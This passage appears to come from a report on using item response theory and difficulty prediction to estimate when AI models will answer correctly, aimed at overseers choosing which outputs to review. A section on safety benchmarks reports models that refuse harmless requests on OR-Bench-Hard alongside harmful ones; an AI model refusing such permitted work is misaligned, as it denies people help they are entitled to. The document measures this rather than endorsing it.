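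The search then combines a plain request with "skills", additions that make it harder to handle, such as a role-play frame or a length limit. Each round picks a request, a number of skills and a compatible set of them, and estimates the target model's pass rate p on the result. The combination earns a reward of 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, which is 1 when the model passes half the time and 0 when it always passes or always fails. The search favours requests and skills that have earned high rewards so far. It adds skills when items are too easy and removes them when items are too hard.

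The search needs only the target model's own answers, so the other panel models can be used to test the Rasch scale. If the scale is right, items that a model passes half the time should have a difficulty equal to its ability. On average they mostly did, and stronger models received harder items, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.97. For individual items, the typical gap between predicted and observed pass rates ranged from 0.14 to 0.34, depending on the model and category, which is more than the 0.08 or so that chance in 40 attempts accounts for. The worst case was a distilled DeepSeek model of 8 billion parameters on harmful requests. The Rasch scale gave it an average pass probability of 0.83 on items that the search had kept because the model passed them about half the time. An overseer using these predictions with a threshold of 80% would have trusted the model on many of those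 requests.

Wang and colleagues also refitted the scale nine times, leaving out one panel model each time. The order of the items hardly changed. The median shift in difficulty was between 0.08 and 0.12, but one item in twenty moved by at least 0.34 to 0.52, depending on the category. A shift of 0.5 can turn a 50% chance of success into 62%. The median shifts were 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as chance would produce if the Rasch model were true. Forty attempts per cell had removed most of the random noise, and the remaining variation depended on which models were in the panel.

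### Models stronger than the panel

The difficulty of an item that no panel model solved has no best estimate. Every increase in b makes a column of zeros a little more probable, so the estimate grows without limit unless a prior limits it, and the result then depends heavily on that prior. Hofmann and colleagues note that all such items in effect receive the same maximum difficulty. In Bulut's data, 27 of the 500 software tasks went unsolved in all 166 runs. Some may be only slightly too hard for the best agents and others impossible, but their columns are identical.

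The zeros do provide a lower limit. If 100 models with θ = 0 all fail an item, its difficulty b is probably above 3.5, because at least one of them would most likely have solved an easier item. A model with θ = 5 would solve the item 82% of the time if b is 3.5, 27% of the time if b is 6, and almost never if b is 20. All three difficulties are compatible with the panel's results, so the overseer has no basis for estimating the stronger model's chance of success on the items for which they bought it. Analysts often drop unsolved items from the calibration because they don't help compare the panel's models, but the overseer will still receive inputs that resemble them.

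The direct fix is to add answers from newer models, which is why Hofmann and colleagues recommend regular refitting. Another option is to predict an item's difficulty from its text. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation instead searches for items on the strong model's boundary and has the old panel attempt them too. Falcon-H1R-7B, a model from outside the panel, refused harmful requests so consistently that it lay far above the panel's ability range of −0.76 to 1.05. A short adaptive test estimated its ability at 4.91, while the full set of anchor items gave 3.60. After the search added 47 boundary items, the two estimates were 3.12 and 3.28, with stated standard errors of 0.05 and 0.03.

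Those standard errors treat the item difficulties as known. On an item with a difficulty of 3.3, the Rasch formula gives the strongest panel model about a 10% chance of passing and an average one less than 4%, or one or two passes in 40 attempts. The difficulty estimates for the new items therefore depend on a handful of successes by much weaker models, and on the assumption that the logistic curve still holds that far from the middle of the scale.

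## Predicting success on questions no model has answered

So far, every difficulty estimate has come from a panel's answers to the item. Most inputs that reach a deployed model are new, so no panel has answered them. Each one adds an empty column to the table of answers, which gives no information about the input's difficulty. An overseer could run the panel on the input, but without a reference answer nobody could mark the panel's answers.

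Giving every new item the same default difficulty b doesn't help predict which ones a model will answer correctly, because the model's θ − b, and therefore P, is then the same for all of them. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Scores* with 41 language models on mathematics questions. Single-ability IRT with a neutral difficulty for each new item had an AUC of 0.500, the AUC of any constant prediction.

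Educational testers have the same problem whenever they write a new exam question. They usually run a field trial, in which they place the question in a real exam, leave it out of the score, and estimate its difficulty from the answers. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes the alternative of predicting difficulty from the question's text, without collecting answers. An overseer who has to decide before anyone has marked any answers can only use this second method.

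### From features to difficulty

The analyst first describes each item by a list of numbers, called its features. These can be an embedding, a long vector that a language model computes from a text in such a way that similar texts get similar vectors. They can also be ratings, for example of how much specialist knowledge the item requires. The analyst then takes items that a panel has already calibrated and fits weights that reproduce their difficulties as closely as possible:

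b̂ = w₀ + w₁f₁ + … + w_kf_k

For a new item, the analyst computes the features, applies the weights, and puts the predicted difficulty b̂ into the response model in place of b.

Because b̂ is an imperfect prediction, the probabilities computed from it are too extreme. Suppose a model's ability is 2.2 units above an item's predicted difficulty, so that the Rasch formula gives P = 0.90. If the errors in b̂ have a standard deviation of one unit, the model will succeed on about 87% of such items. If the standard deviation is two units, it will succeed on about 80%. The success rate falls below 90% because P is already near its maximum, so an item's being one unit harder than predicted lowers the chance of success more than its being one unit easier raises it. An overseer can correct for this by averaging P over the likely errors in b̂.

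Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, applied the method to 172 language models and 217,268 questions from 22 HELM datasets, covering both capability and safety. Their features were embeddings of 4,096 numbers from the open-weight model Llama-3-8B. They put a short description of the dataset before each question so that one set of weights could serve all the datasets. In a talk on the paper, they described two ways to find the weights. The analyst can calibrate the items first and then fit the weights to the resulting difficulties, or can choose the weights and the abilities together to maximize the probability of the whole table of answers.

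Across the datasets, the predicted difficulties fitted the models' answers about as well as difficulties estimated from those answers. Embeddings from a different model, Mistral 7B, led to the same conclusion.

The paper's most prominent AUC figures, however, are for questions the panel had answered. When Truong and colleagues hid a fifth of the cells in the table, the Rasch model predicted them with an AUC of 0.83, but other models' answers to those questions were still visible. They also used calibrated difficulties to estimate one model's ability from 50 random questions and predict its answers to another 50. The AUC averaged 0.78, compared with 0.50 for the model's average score. The 0.78 is the informative figure, because an average score gives all 50 questions the same probability and would have an AUC of 0.5 even if it were exactly right. The gap is therefore not evidence that an average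 depends too much on the sample of questions, as they take it to be.

They also found that much of the predictive power came from the difficulty of the questions and less from the abilities of the models. They attribute this to the data having about a thousand times as many questions as models. An overseer therefore lacks the quantity that matters most, which is the difficulty of the new input.

Truong and colleagues then used the predictor to train a language model that writes questions of a requested difficulty. The generator produces 64 candidates and keeps the one whose predicted difficulty is closest to the request. On test requests, the predicted difficulty differed from the requested difficulty by 0.15 on average. This difference would be just as small if the predictor were wrong about how hard the questions are. For a better check using real answers, they gave original and generated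 questions from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, to eight models not used in the calibration. The abilities estimated from the two sets correlated at 0.81.

### Coding agents

The difficulty of a coding task depends on more than its text, because the agent must also find its way around existing code and pass hidden tests. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) therefore took features from four sources: the problem statement, the state of the code repository, the tests, and the reference solution. They turned these into embeddings and had a language model rate each task on 15 criteria, such as how easy a solution is to check and how much knowledge of the field the task requires. They fitted a Rasch model to the agents' results, froze the difficulties, and predicted them from the features by ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. This worked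 better than fitting everything at once.

Ge and colleagues gave an agent's language model and its scaffold separate abilities and added the two:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)))

Leaderboards for different benchmarks rarely list the same agents, but they often share models and scaffolds, so the split lets researchers put several benchmarks on one scale. It also predicts results for new combinations of known models and scaffolds. When Ge and colleagues hid individual results, the sum of the model and scaffold abilities predicted them nearly as well as a separate ability for each agent did. They warn that this may change as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

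They tested the difficulty predictor on four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro cover software repair, Terminal-Bench 2.0 covers command-line work, and GSO covers making programs run faster. The table gives the AUC on tasks they withheld from fitting.

| Predictor | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's average success rate | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
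| Ratings of the problem statement alone | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| Ratings and embeddings from all sources | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| IRT fitted on the withheld answers too | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

The last row shows how well a single-ability model does when it has already seen the answers, so it serves as a ceiling. On SWE-bench Verified, the full set of features closes a little over half the gap between the baseline and that ceiling.

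An overseer would do worse than this, because some of the features come from the reference solution and the tests. Benchmark designers, for whom Ge and colleagues built the method, have both. Someone who has just handed an agent a new bug to fix has neither. With ratings of the problem statement alone, the AUC on SWE-bench Verified is 0.786, which covers 30% of the distance. On GSO it is 0.710, no better than knowing each agent's average. (An overseer would normally have the repository as well, which should help somewhat.)

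Ge and colleagues also trained on three benchmarks and predicted the results on the fourth, leaving out agents whose model or scaffold was new. On SWE-bench Pro, the best predictor, which used ratings alone, reached 0.696, against 0.571 for the baseline and 0.913 for the ceiling. On GSO, the figures were 0.743, 0.637 and 0.912. Ge and colleagues call such predictions a coarse first estimate, to be refined once some agents have attempted the tasks.

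It is much easier to predict how a new agent will do on old tasks. For new combinations of known models and scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, the AUC was 0.930. Using only each task's success rate among other agents gave an AUC of 0.852, slightly better than the full set of features achieved on new tasks, although the two tests cover different results. An overseer who has just replaced one agent with another can therefore use old records, as long as other agents have attempted the same inputs.

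### Ranking questions and ranking models

The baseline in the table gives an agent the same probability of success on every task, so its AUC for any single agent must be 0.5. Its AUC on SWE-bench Verified is higher, at 0.718, because Ge and colleagues pool the results of all agents, and a predictor can score well on pooled results just by giving stronger agents higher probabilities.

An example shows how large this effect can be. Model A answers eight of ten questions correctly and model B answers two of ten. A predictor gives A a probability of 0.8 on every question and B a probability of 0.2. Pairing each of the ten successes with each of the ten failures makes 100 pairs. In 64 pairs, a success by A faces a failure by B, and the predictor orders them correctly. In 32 pairs, both results come from the same model, and these ties count half. In the remaining four pairs, the order is wrong.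 The AUC is (64 + 16) / 100 = 0.80, but the predictor doesn't help in choosing which of A's ten answers to check.

An analyst can avoid the mixture by calculating AUC within a single question or a single model. Within a question, AUC measures how well the predictor ranks the models, which is useful for choosing a model to answer that question. Within a model, it measures how well the predictor ranks the questions. An overseer with one deployed model and a limited number of reviews needs the ranking of questions.

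Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, report the two directions separately. Their response model gives the log-odds that model i answers question j correctly as

α_i + u_i · φ(e_j).

Here e_j is the embedding of the question, and φ is a small neural network that reduces it to a few numbers describing what the question requires. The vector u_i holds the model's strengths on those dimensions, and α_i is its general level. In the Rasch version, the predicted order of difficulty is the same for every model. The product u_i · φ(e_j) allows a question to be easy for one model and hard for another. JE-IRT, which places models and questions in a shared space, also allows this.

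Shang and colleagues took 11 kinds of task, which they call scenarios, from the HELM data that Truong and colleagues had used. The scenarios include factual questions and mathematics, and each has between 436 and 29,407 questions. When the training and test questions came from the same scenario, the predictor ranked both models and questions well. When they came from different scenarios, its ranking of models was often still useful, but its ranking of questions was close to chance.

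This difference makes sense. A model that is strong at mathematics is usually strong at factual recall too, so a ranking of models carries over from one to the other. But what makes a mathematics problem hard has little to do with what makes a fact obscure, so learning to rank mathematics problems by difficulty helps little in ranking factual questions.

The results are also weaker than they look, because Shang and colleagues summarise each set of AUC values by its 90th percentile, the value that only a tenth of them exceed. If the 90th percentile across models is close to 0.5, the ranking of questions is no better than about chance for nine models in ten, and it must be worse for many. The same summary also makes the rankings of models look better than they are. For a question that 30 models answer correctly and 30 incorrectly, random predictions have an AUC above 0.60 about one time in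 ten, so a 90th percentile of 0.60 would be compatible with no skill. The median would have better shown what an overseer can expect.

Within a scenario, the multidimensional model ranked AI models better than the Rasch version. Its advantage over a separate penalised regression for each AI model varied by scenario. An overseer with many marked answers from the deployed model may therefore be able to train a predictor on those answers alone, without a panel.

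### Rating what a question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) took that approach in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They object that IRT parameters depend on the panel and the benchmarks and go out of date as both change. They replace fitted difficulty with 18 rubrics, each of which defines levels of one demand from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven concern general capabilities, such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five concern areas of knowledge. The other two concern how unusual the question is and how much work it contains. For example, ten easy additions are harder to get entirely right than one, although none of them requires better arithmetic. They also measure how hard the answer is to guess, separately from the 18 rubrics.

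The language model GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the rubrics, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. The collection of rated items is called ADeLe, for annotated demand levels.

Each model then gets a success curve for each demand. To draw the curve for logical reasoning, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues take the items at level 3 of that demand whose other demands are no higher than 3, and compute the model's success rate on them. They do the same at the other levels and fit a falling logistic curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, so, as in IRT, a model has a 50% chance of success at its ability level. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had abilities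 of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, requires level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning, and the model answered 90.5% of the set correctly. It answered 13.3% correctly on the hard part of the competition set OlymMATH, where some demands reach 4 and 5.

Adding another model to the comparison doesn't change these abilities. But they depend on the wording of the rubrics and on the language model that applies them, so a new rater would need to be checked against the old one.

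To predict single answers, they trained a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, on the ratings and the recorded results of each of 15 models. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, several Llama 3 models, and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. The 2025 preprint of the same paper compares this predictor with a random forest trained on word embeddings and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question. The AUC values measure how well each predictor ranks questions for one model at a time, which is what an overseer needs. They are averages across models, with more weight given to more accurate models. The figures in brackets are the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

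| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.747 (0.037) |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.480 (0.114) |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, a predictor trained on the demand ratings ranks questions no better than the fine-tuned Llama, but its probabilities are more accurate. Once the ratings existed, training the predictor took four seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama.

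All three predictors do worse on new benchmarks. To estimate roughly how the drop in AUC from 0.84 to 0.75 affects an overseer, suppose a fifth of a model's answers are wrong, the overseer has time to review a fifth of all the answers, and the predictor's scores follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers. Reviewing the lowest-scored answers would then catch about 57% of the errors at an AUC of 0.84 and 45% at 0.75, compared with 20% for random review.

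The decline was steeper for reasoning models. For GPT-4o, the AUC of the demand ratings fell from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks. For o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, it fell from 0.853 to 0.710, although the predicted probabilities remained well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.015. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that the collection has too few very hard items to show where such models fail, and that it lacks tasks for many combinations of demands. Both problems will be worse for the models of late 2026, which are far stronger than o1.

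These AUC values also depend on how varied the test items are. The distilled Qwen model succeeds on 90.5% of GSM8K items and 13.3% of items from the hard part of OlymMATH. On an equal mix of the two, a predictor that could only tell which benchmark an item came from would have an AUC of 0.89, though it would do no better than chance within either benchmark. An overseer whose inputs all resemble one another should therefore expect a lower AUC than the one measured across 20 benchmarks, and should measure it on a marked sample of those inputs. The same caution applies to routers, which are programs that use such predictions to choose a model for each query.

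### Tagged abilities and task averages

An analyst can tag the abilities an item requires instead of rating how much it demands. Zhang and colleagues listed 35 mathematical abilities, some of them areas of knowledge, such as algebra and geometry, and others mental operations, such as solving a problem in several steps. A language model tagged each benchmark question with the abilities it requires, and experts reviewed the whole list of abilities and a tenth of the tags. A neural network then estimated the 35 abilities for each of 41 models, 35 open and 6 proprietary. The network's weights can't be negative, so a higher ability never lowers the predicted chance of success.

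For a new question, the network uses only the tags and sets difficulty and discrimination to neutral defaults. Even so, it ranked new questions from the same benchmark with a mean per-model AUC above 0.81. When Zhang and colleagues estimated abilities on one mathematics benchmark and predicted answers on another, the mean AUCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.81. Similar lists for physics, chemistry and computer science gave values between 0.77 and 0.79.

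The single-ability IRT baseline, which had an AUC of 0.500, treated all new questions as equally hard, so comparing against it provides little evidence about the value of having many abilities. A fairer baseline would have had one ability and a predicted difficulty for each question. The AUC of any one model is also noisy, because the test questions were only a tenth of each benchmark. On the two smaller sets of questions, random predictions had AUC values with standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.13.

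Zhang and colleagues found that predictions carry over to another benchmark, whereas Shang and colleagues found that rankings of questions mostly don't carry over to another scenario. One explanation is that Zhang's benchmarks are more alike, since they all contain mathematics and a geometry question requires similar skills in each. The type of feature probably matters too. An embedding mostly reflects a question's subject and wording, so a predictor trained on embeddings may learn which topics happened to be hard in the training data. On new benchmarks, a predictor using word embeddings had an AUC of 0.398 for GPT-4o, so it tended to score the model's failures above its successes. A rating of the reasoning a question requires means the same thing on any benchmark. Ratings also beat embeddings on both coding benchmarks that Ge and colleagues withheld, though only by 0.02 to 0.03.

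In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected a larger dataset, named WILD, of 65 models' answers to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. They fitted a multidimensional response model to the answers of 55 models. Each of the other ten answered a few well-chosen items, and the response model predicted that AI model's accuracy on 112 tasks it had not attempted. The average error was under 7 percentage points after 16 items and under 6 after 128.

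The other 55 models had already answered every item in those 112 tasks, so the items' difficulties were known and only the model under test was new to them. The error is also for the average over a task, which a predictor can get right without knowing which answers are right. WILD shows that a short test can place a new model on an existing scale, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict which new inputs the model will get wrong.

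Some items require far longer answers than others, so Krumdick and colleagues divided the information from each item by its expected number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. This reduced the number of tokens the short test needed to get the error below 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000. Their main analysis leaves out reasoning models, but they saw no significant loss of accuracy in a small trial with one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 16 tasks.

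### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

Overseers without a fitted predictor tend to judge difficulty by their own standards. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) distinguishes human difficulty, which is an item's position on a scale fitted to people's results, from model difficulty, which depends on the share of repeated attempts at the item on which a particular model succeeds.

The two often agree. Ge and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Fengyuan Liu and colleagues that the IRT difficulty of a task for AI models rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need to complete it. Each doubling of that time therefore adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from one hour to two or from two hours to four.

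Surprising failures can still occur when there is agreement on average. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. They used five kinds of task, each with its own measure of difficulty, such as the number of carries in an addition or the number of letters in an anagram. A study with human participants helped the researchers choose these measures and convert them to a common scale, the percentage of people expected to fail.

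Success rates fell as difficulty for humans rose, and the correlations were high with one exception. But the larger and more heavily trained models did not become reliable on the easy items. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and high-difficulty items. No LLaMA model reached 60% even at the lowest difficulty level, after correcting for guessing on the multiple-choice science questions. Only GPT-4 came close to perfect at any difficulty level, and only on easy science questions.

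Those error rates are out of date, but they show a weakness in the response model. In the logistic formula, the chance of success approaches 100% as items get easier. If a model's success rate levels off at 60% on the items that people find easiest, no value of θ can describe it on a scale of human difficulty, and the formula would need an upper limit below 1. If that limit is below the overseer's threshold τ, human difficulty can't define a competence region, even among the easiest items.

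Truong and colleagues offer a possible reason why the two kinds of difficulty differ, though they have not tested it. They could predict a model's ability quite well from the amount of computation used to train it, and they suggest that a question is hard for a model when the model's training data contained few similar texts. An obscure fact and a simple puzzle in an unusual format would then both be hard for the model, though people would find only the fact difficult.

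Language models are poor at predicting which questions people find hard. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), a study of questions from a US national school assessment, compares predicted difficulties with pupils' actual results. When language models estimated the difficulty directly, the correlations were between −0.14 and 0.14. Older word embeddings reached 0.36 and 0.30 for two of the three school grades, but −0.04 for the third. Having language models simulate pupils of different ability worked better than asking for an estimate.

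GPT-4o's ratings were useful in ADeLe even though it is also a language model. One likely reason is that it rated the specific demands of each question and did not have to estimate how hard the question would be for any person or model. The random forest then learned from each model's record how those demands affected that model's chance of success.

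## How many abilities benchmark scores reveal

Most of the predictions described so far use a single ability, θ, for each AI model. If a model is stronger at mathematics than at history, an overseer who relies on one θ will check too many of its mathematics answers and too few of its history answers. Psychologists have argued about whether people have one general mental ability or several since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed that one general factor underlies all mental tests. L. L. Thurstone argued in 1938 for a set of separate abilities. Researchers now apply the methods that grew out of that dispute to AI models, and their answers range from one ability to three.

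### Testing for more than one ability

Factor analysis uses the correlations between test scores across the panel. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the underlying ability. If there is only one ability, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Suppose two mathematics tests in a larger set have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7. With only one ability, their correlation should be 0.56. If it is actually 0.75, the two tests have something in common besides general ability, and the analyst may add a second factor.

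Several indices summarise how well a given number of factors fits:

- SRMR (standardised root mean square residual) is the typical gap between a real correlation and the one the factors imply.
- RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) measures misfit per degree of freedom, so extra parameters don't automatically improve it. By common cut-offs, a value below 0.05 is good and one above 0.08 is poor.
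- CFI (comparative fit index) measures the improvement over a baseline in which the tests are uncorrelated. A value above 0.95 is good and one below 0.90 is poor.

Parallel analysis helps decide how many factors to keep. Even a table of random numbers contains accidental correlations, so a first factor always appears to explain something. The analyst therefore generates many random tables of the same size and keeps a factor from the real data only if it explains more variance than the factor of the same rank does in 95% of the random tables.

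Analysts can also work with single answers by fitting a response model with one ability, subtracting the predicted P from each result, and correlating the residuals between items. Under local independence, these correlations should be close to zero. If the residuals of the chemistry items rise and fall together across the panel, the models probably differ in a separate chemistry ability.

Held-out prediction is the most direct test for an overseer's purposes. The analyst hides some answers, fits response models with one, two or more abilities to the rest, and compares the probabilities the models assign to the hidden answers. Each model's score is the sum of the natural logarithms of those probabilities, in nats. The analyst has to hide answers because adding abilities nearly always improves the fit to the data used for fitting. With hundreds of thousands of hidden answers, this test can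 detect a second ability that makes almost no practical difference, so the gain per answer matters as well as the total.

### The case for one ability

Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, analysed two versions of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The first had 3,792 models and the second had 1,543, with average scores for each model on six benchmarks. In the first version, the benchmarks' loadings on a single factor ranged from 0.65 for TruthfulQA to nearly 1 for ARC, a set of school science questions. Based on the average squared loading, that factor explains about 77% of the variance in scores. Federiakin concludes that a single general ability underlies scores on all the benchmarks.

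The fit indices support this only in part. The SRMR was 0.054, so the correlations implied by one factor were usually close to the observed correlations. But the RMSEA was 0.304, far above the limit for an acceptable fit. The two indices can diverge because one factor explains nearly all the variance in some of these benchmarks, so even a small unexplained correlation is large compared with the remaining variance.

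Federiakin then improved the fit by letting scores on chosen pairs of benchmarks correlate in ways that general ability doesn't explain. MMLU and GSM8K, which both contain mathematics, had a residual correlation of 0.40. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and TruthfulQA had one of −0.56. With both correlations added, the RMSEA was still 0.209. The fit was better for the second leaderboard, where the RMSEA, with scores corrected for guessing, was 0.092 at first and 0.052 after four such correlations were added.

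Each added correlation acts as a small extra factor shared by only two benchmarks, so the improved fit is evidence for a general ability plus narrower skills. Federiakin did not try a model with several full factors, because there was no theory of what they should be and because they would probably correlate almost perfectly. The second reason is less convincing for the newer leaderboard, where one factor explains about 54% of the variance overall and only 32% for the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. Some of the unexplained variance on those problems is likely to be noise, since a typical model solved only about 2% of them and the analysis used a scale that magnifies small differences near zero.

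Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, give a reason to expect one dominant ability. They hypothesise that the basic training task language models share, predicting the next piece of internet text, affects performance across benchmarks more than any later training does. They describe the assumption of one dominant ability as validated on five MMLU subjects, but their experiments don't compare one ability with several. They show that items related weakly or negatively to the other items tend to be faulty. On the MMLU data, their index ranked a faulty item as more suspicious than a sound one 86% of the time. This result fits one dominant ability, with stronger models doing better on nearly all sound items, but two highly correlated abilities would produce the same pattern.

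The argument also needs an extra step, because factor analysis explains differences between models, and a training task that all models share can't produce differences. A single factor would appear if models differed mainly in how much training they had received. The finding by Truong and colleagues that training computation predicts ability quite well fits this explanation. The explanation is less plausible for behaviour that developers add afterwards, each in their own way, such as refusing harmful requests.

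A much smaller study also reports one ability. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, used answers from 29 models to 428 items from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions in eight subject areas. After removing the general factor, they found that the average correlation between two items was about the same whether the items came from the same area (−0.462) or different areas (−0.466). This is evidence against separate subject abilities, but the models answered only 17% of the items correctly on average, so subject strengths would be hard to detect.

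Their main statistic is much weaker evidence. It is McDonald's omega, which they interpret as the share of common variance due to the general factor, and its value was 0.998. They computed it from the discriminations of a one-ability fit, with the formula

ω = (Σλ)² / ((Σλ)² + Σ(1 − λ²)),

where λ is an item's loading. The formula has no term for a second factor. The first sum is squared, so it also approaches 1 as the test gets longer. With 428 items that each have a loading of only 0.2, ω would be 0.95.

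### Two abilities in MMLU

MMLU's designers sorted its 57 subjects into broad groups, one of which is STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* gives each of its 1,000 models one ability for the 3,153 STEM items and another for the remaining 10,889 items. This grouping predates the results, so it couldn't have been chosen because it happened to show a difference.

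The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965. A separate check, which used equal numbers of items from each group and corrected the scores for measurement error, gave 0.977. If there were only one ability, both figures should be 1.

The model with two abilities also predicted hidden answers better, by 243.6 nats over 703,696 answers. The improvement was about eight times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But it is only 0.00035 nats per answer. If the one-ability model gave the actual result a probability of 0.7000, the two-ability model would typically give it 0.7002.

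A division into STEM and everything else may hide larger differences, because STEM includes subjects that depend heavily on factual recall. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimated a separate ability for each of 56 MMLU subjects, using 4,272 models. Their method pulls the subject abilities towards a common one, and they used cross-validation to choose how strongly. For most subjects, ranking the models by subject ability gave almost the same order as ranking them by general ability. The rank correlation was 0.997 for college biology, for example, but 0.886 for high school mathematics, 0.847 for abstract algebra and 0.442 for college mathematics.

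The figure for college mathematics is probably too low, because the subject has only about 100 items and many models do little better than guessing on them. High school mathematics has more items but still departs from the general order, as do high school physics (0.906) and elementary mathematics (0.936). Separating quantitative subjects from the rest would therefore probably give a correlation below 0.965.

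### Several abilities in safety benchmarks

The evidence for several abilities is stronger in safety testing, where a "right" answer is a safe or truthful one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a factor analysis on eight safety benchmarks, using the 134 of their 192 AI models that had a valid score on every item. They first fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave each AI model eight ability estimates, and then analysed the correlations between those estimates.

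One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly (RMSEA 0.32). Two factors explained 69% (CFI 0.88) and three explained 77% (CFI 0.97), but none of the three solutions fitted closely by RMSEA. One form of parallel analysis retained three factors and another retained two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the three-factor solution but consider only the finding of at least two abilities robust.

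They call the first factor refusal strictness. Models that refuse more of the harmful requests in HarmBench and SORRY-Bench also refuse more of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, where refusing counts as a failure. Ability on OR-Bench-Hard therefore correlates negatively with ability on the other two (−0.67 to −0.77). A single ability can account for this if the OR-Bench items have negative discrimination, and that pattern appears in their one-ability fit. The better evidence for a second ability is the factor they call truthfulness, whose correlation with refusal strictness is only 0.01.

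The third factor, contextual harm, rests on just two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC. It has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

The factors also match the scoring methods, which may explain part of the result. All four benchmarks in the refusal factor use a language model as judge. Both benchmarks in the contextual-harm factor use string matching, which looks for set phrases in the answer. The truthfulness factor combines TruthfulQA, scored with a text-similarity measure, and Do-Not-Answer, scored with a trained classifier. Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, so by subject it would belong with HarmBench. If string matching misclassifies the same models' answers on two benchmarks, the scores will correlate even without a shared ability. Rescoring all eight benchmarks with one judge would show how much of the structure remains.

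Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted multidimensional response models directly to the 134 models' answers to 5,055 items and tested them on AI models withheld from the fitting. A second ability improved the prediction by 14,718 nats, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. Averaged over the roughly 677,000 answers, the gain from the second ability is 0.022 nats per answer, about 60 times the gain in MMLU. This ratio is only a rough guide because the two tests withhold data in different ways. The geometric mean probability given to the actual answers rises from 0.660 with one ability to 0.674 with two and 0.681 with three.

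One factor explains 47% of the variance on the safety benchmarks, not far below the 54% on Federiakin's second leaderboard. But Federiakin reports one general ability, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report several. They disagree partly about what to call a general factor that leaves much of the variance unexplained. An overseer needs to know how inaccurate predictions would be if they assumed a single ability.

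### What a correlation of 0.965 means for one question

The size of the error follows from the correlation between the two MMLU abilities, which is 0.965. Both abilities have a standard deviation of 1, so the variance of the gap between them is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.965 = 0.07, and its standard deviation is √0.07, or about 0.26.

Suppose an overseer uses a model's measured non-STEM ability to predict its success on a STEM item with a = 1. If the prediction is 50% and the model's STEM ability is 0.26 higher than its non-STEM ability, the true chance is about 57%. If the prediction is 90% and the STEM ability is 0.26 lower, the true chance is about 87%. The table shows the results of the same calculation for the other correlations, always with a gap of one standard deviation and a = 1.

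| Abilities the overseer treats as one | Correlation | Standard deviation of the gap | True chance when the prediction is 50% and the gap favours the model | True chance when the prediction is 90% and the gap goes against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM and non-STEM, equal-length check | 0.977 | 0.21 | 55% | 88% |
| STEM and non-STEM, two-ability model | 0.965 | 0.26 | 57% | 87% |
| Refusal strictness and contextual harm | 0.65 | 0.84 | 70% | 80% |
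| Refusal strictness and truthfulness | 0.01 | 1.41 | 80% | 69% |

The gap in the MMLU rows hardly matters for ranking models. Of the 50 best models on the whole benchmark, 39 are also among the 50 best on STEM. The other 11 (22%) drop out, but the same share drops out when randomly chosen groups of 19 subjects replace STEM, so the change in ranking is not specific to STEM. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* reports both results but presents the STEM result as a drawback of relying on the overall score.

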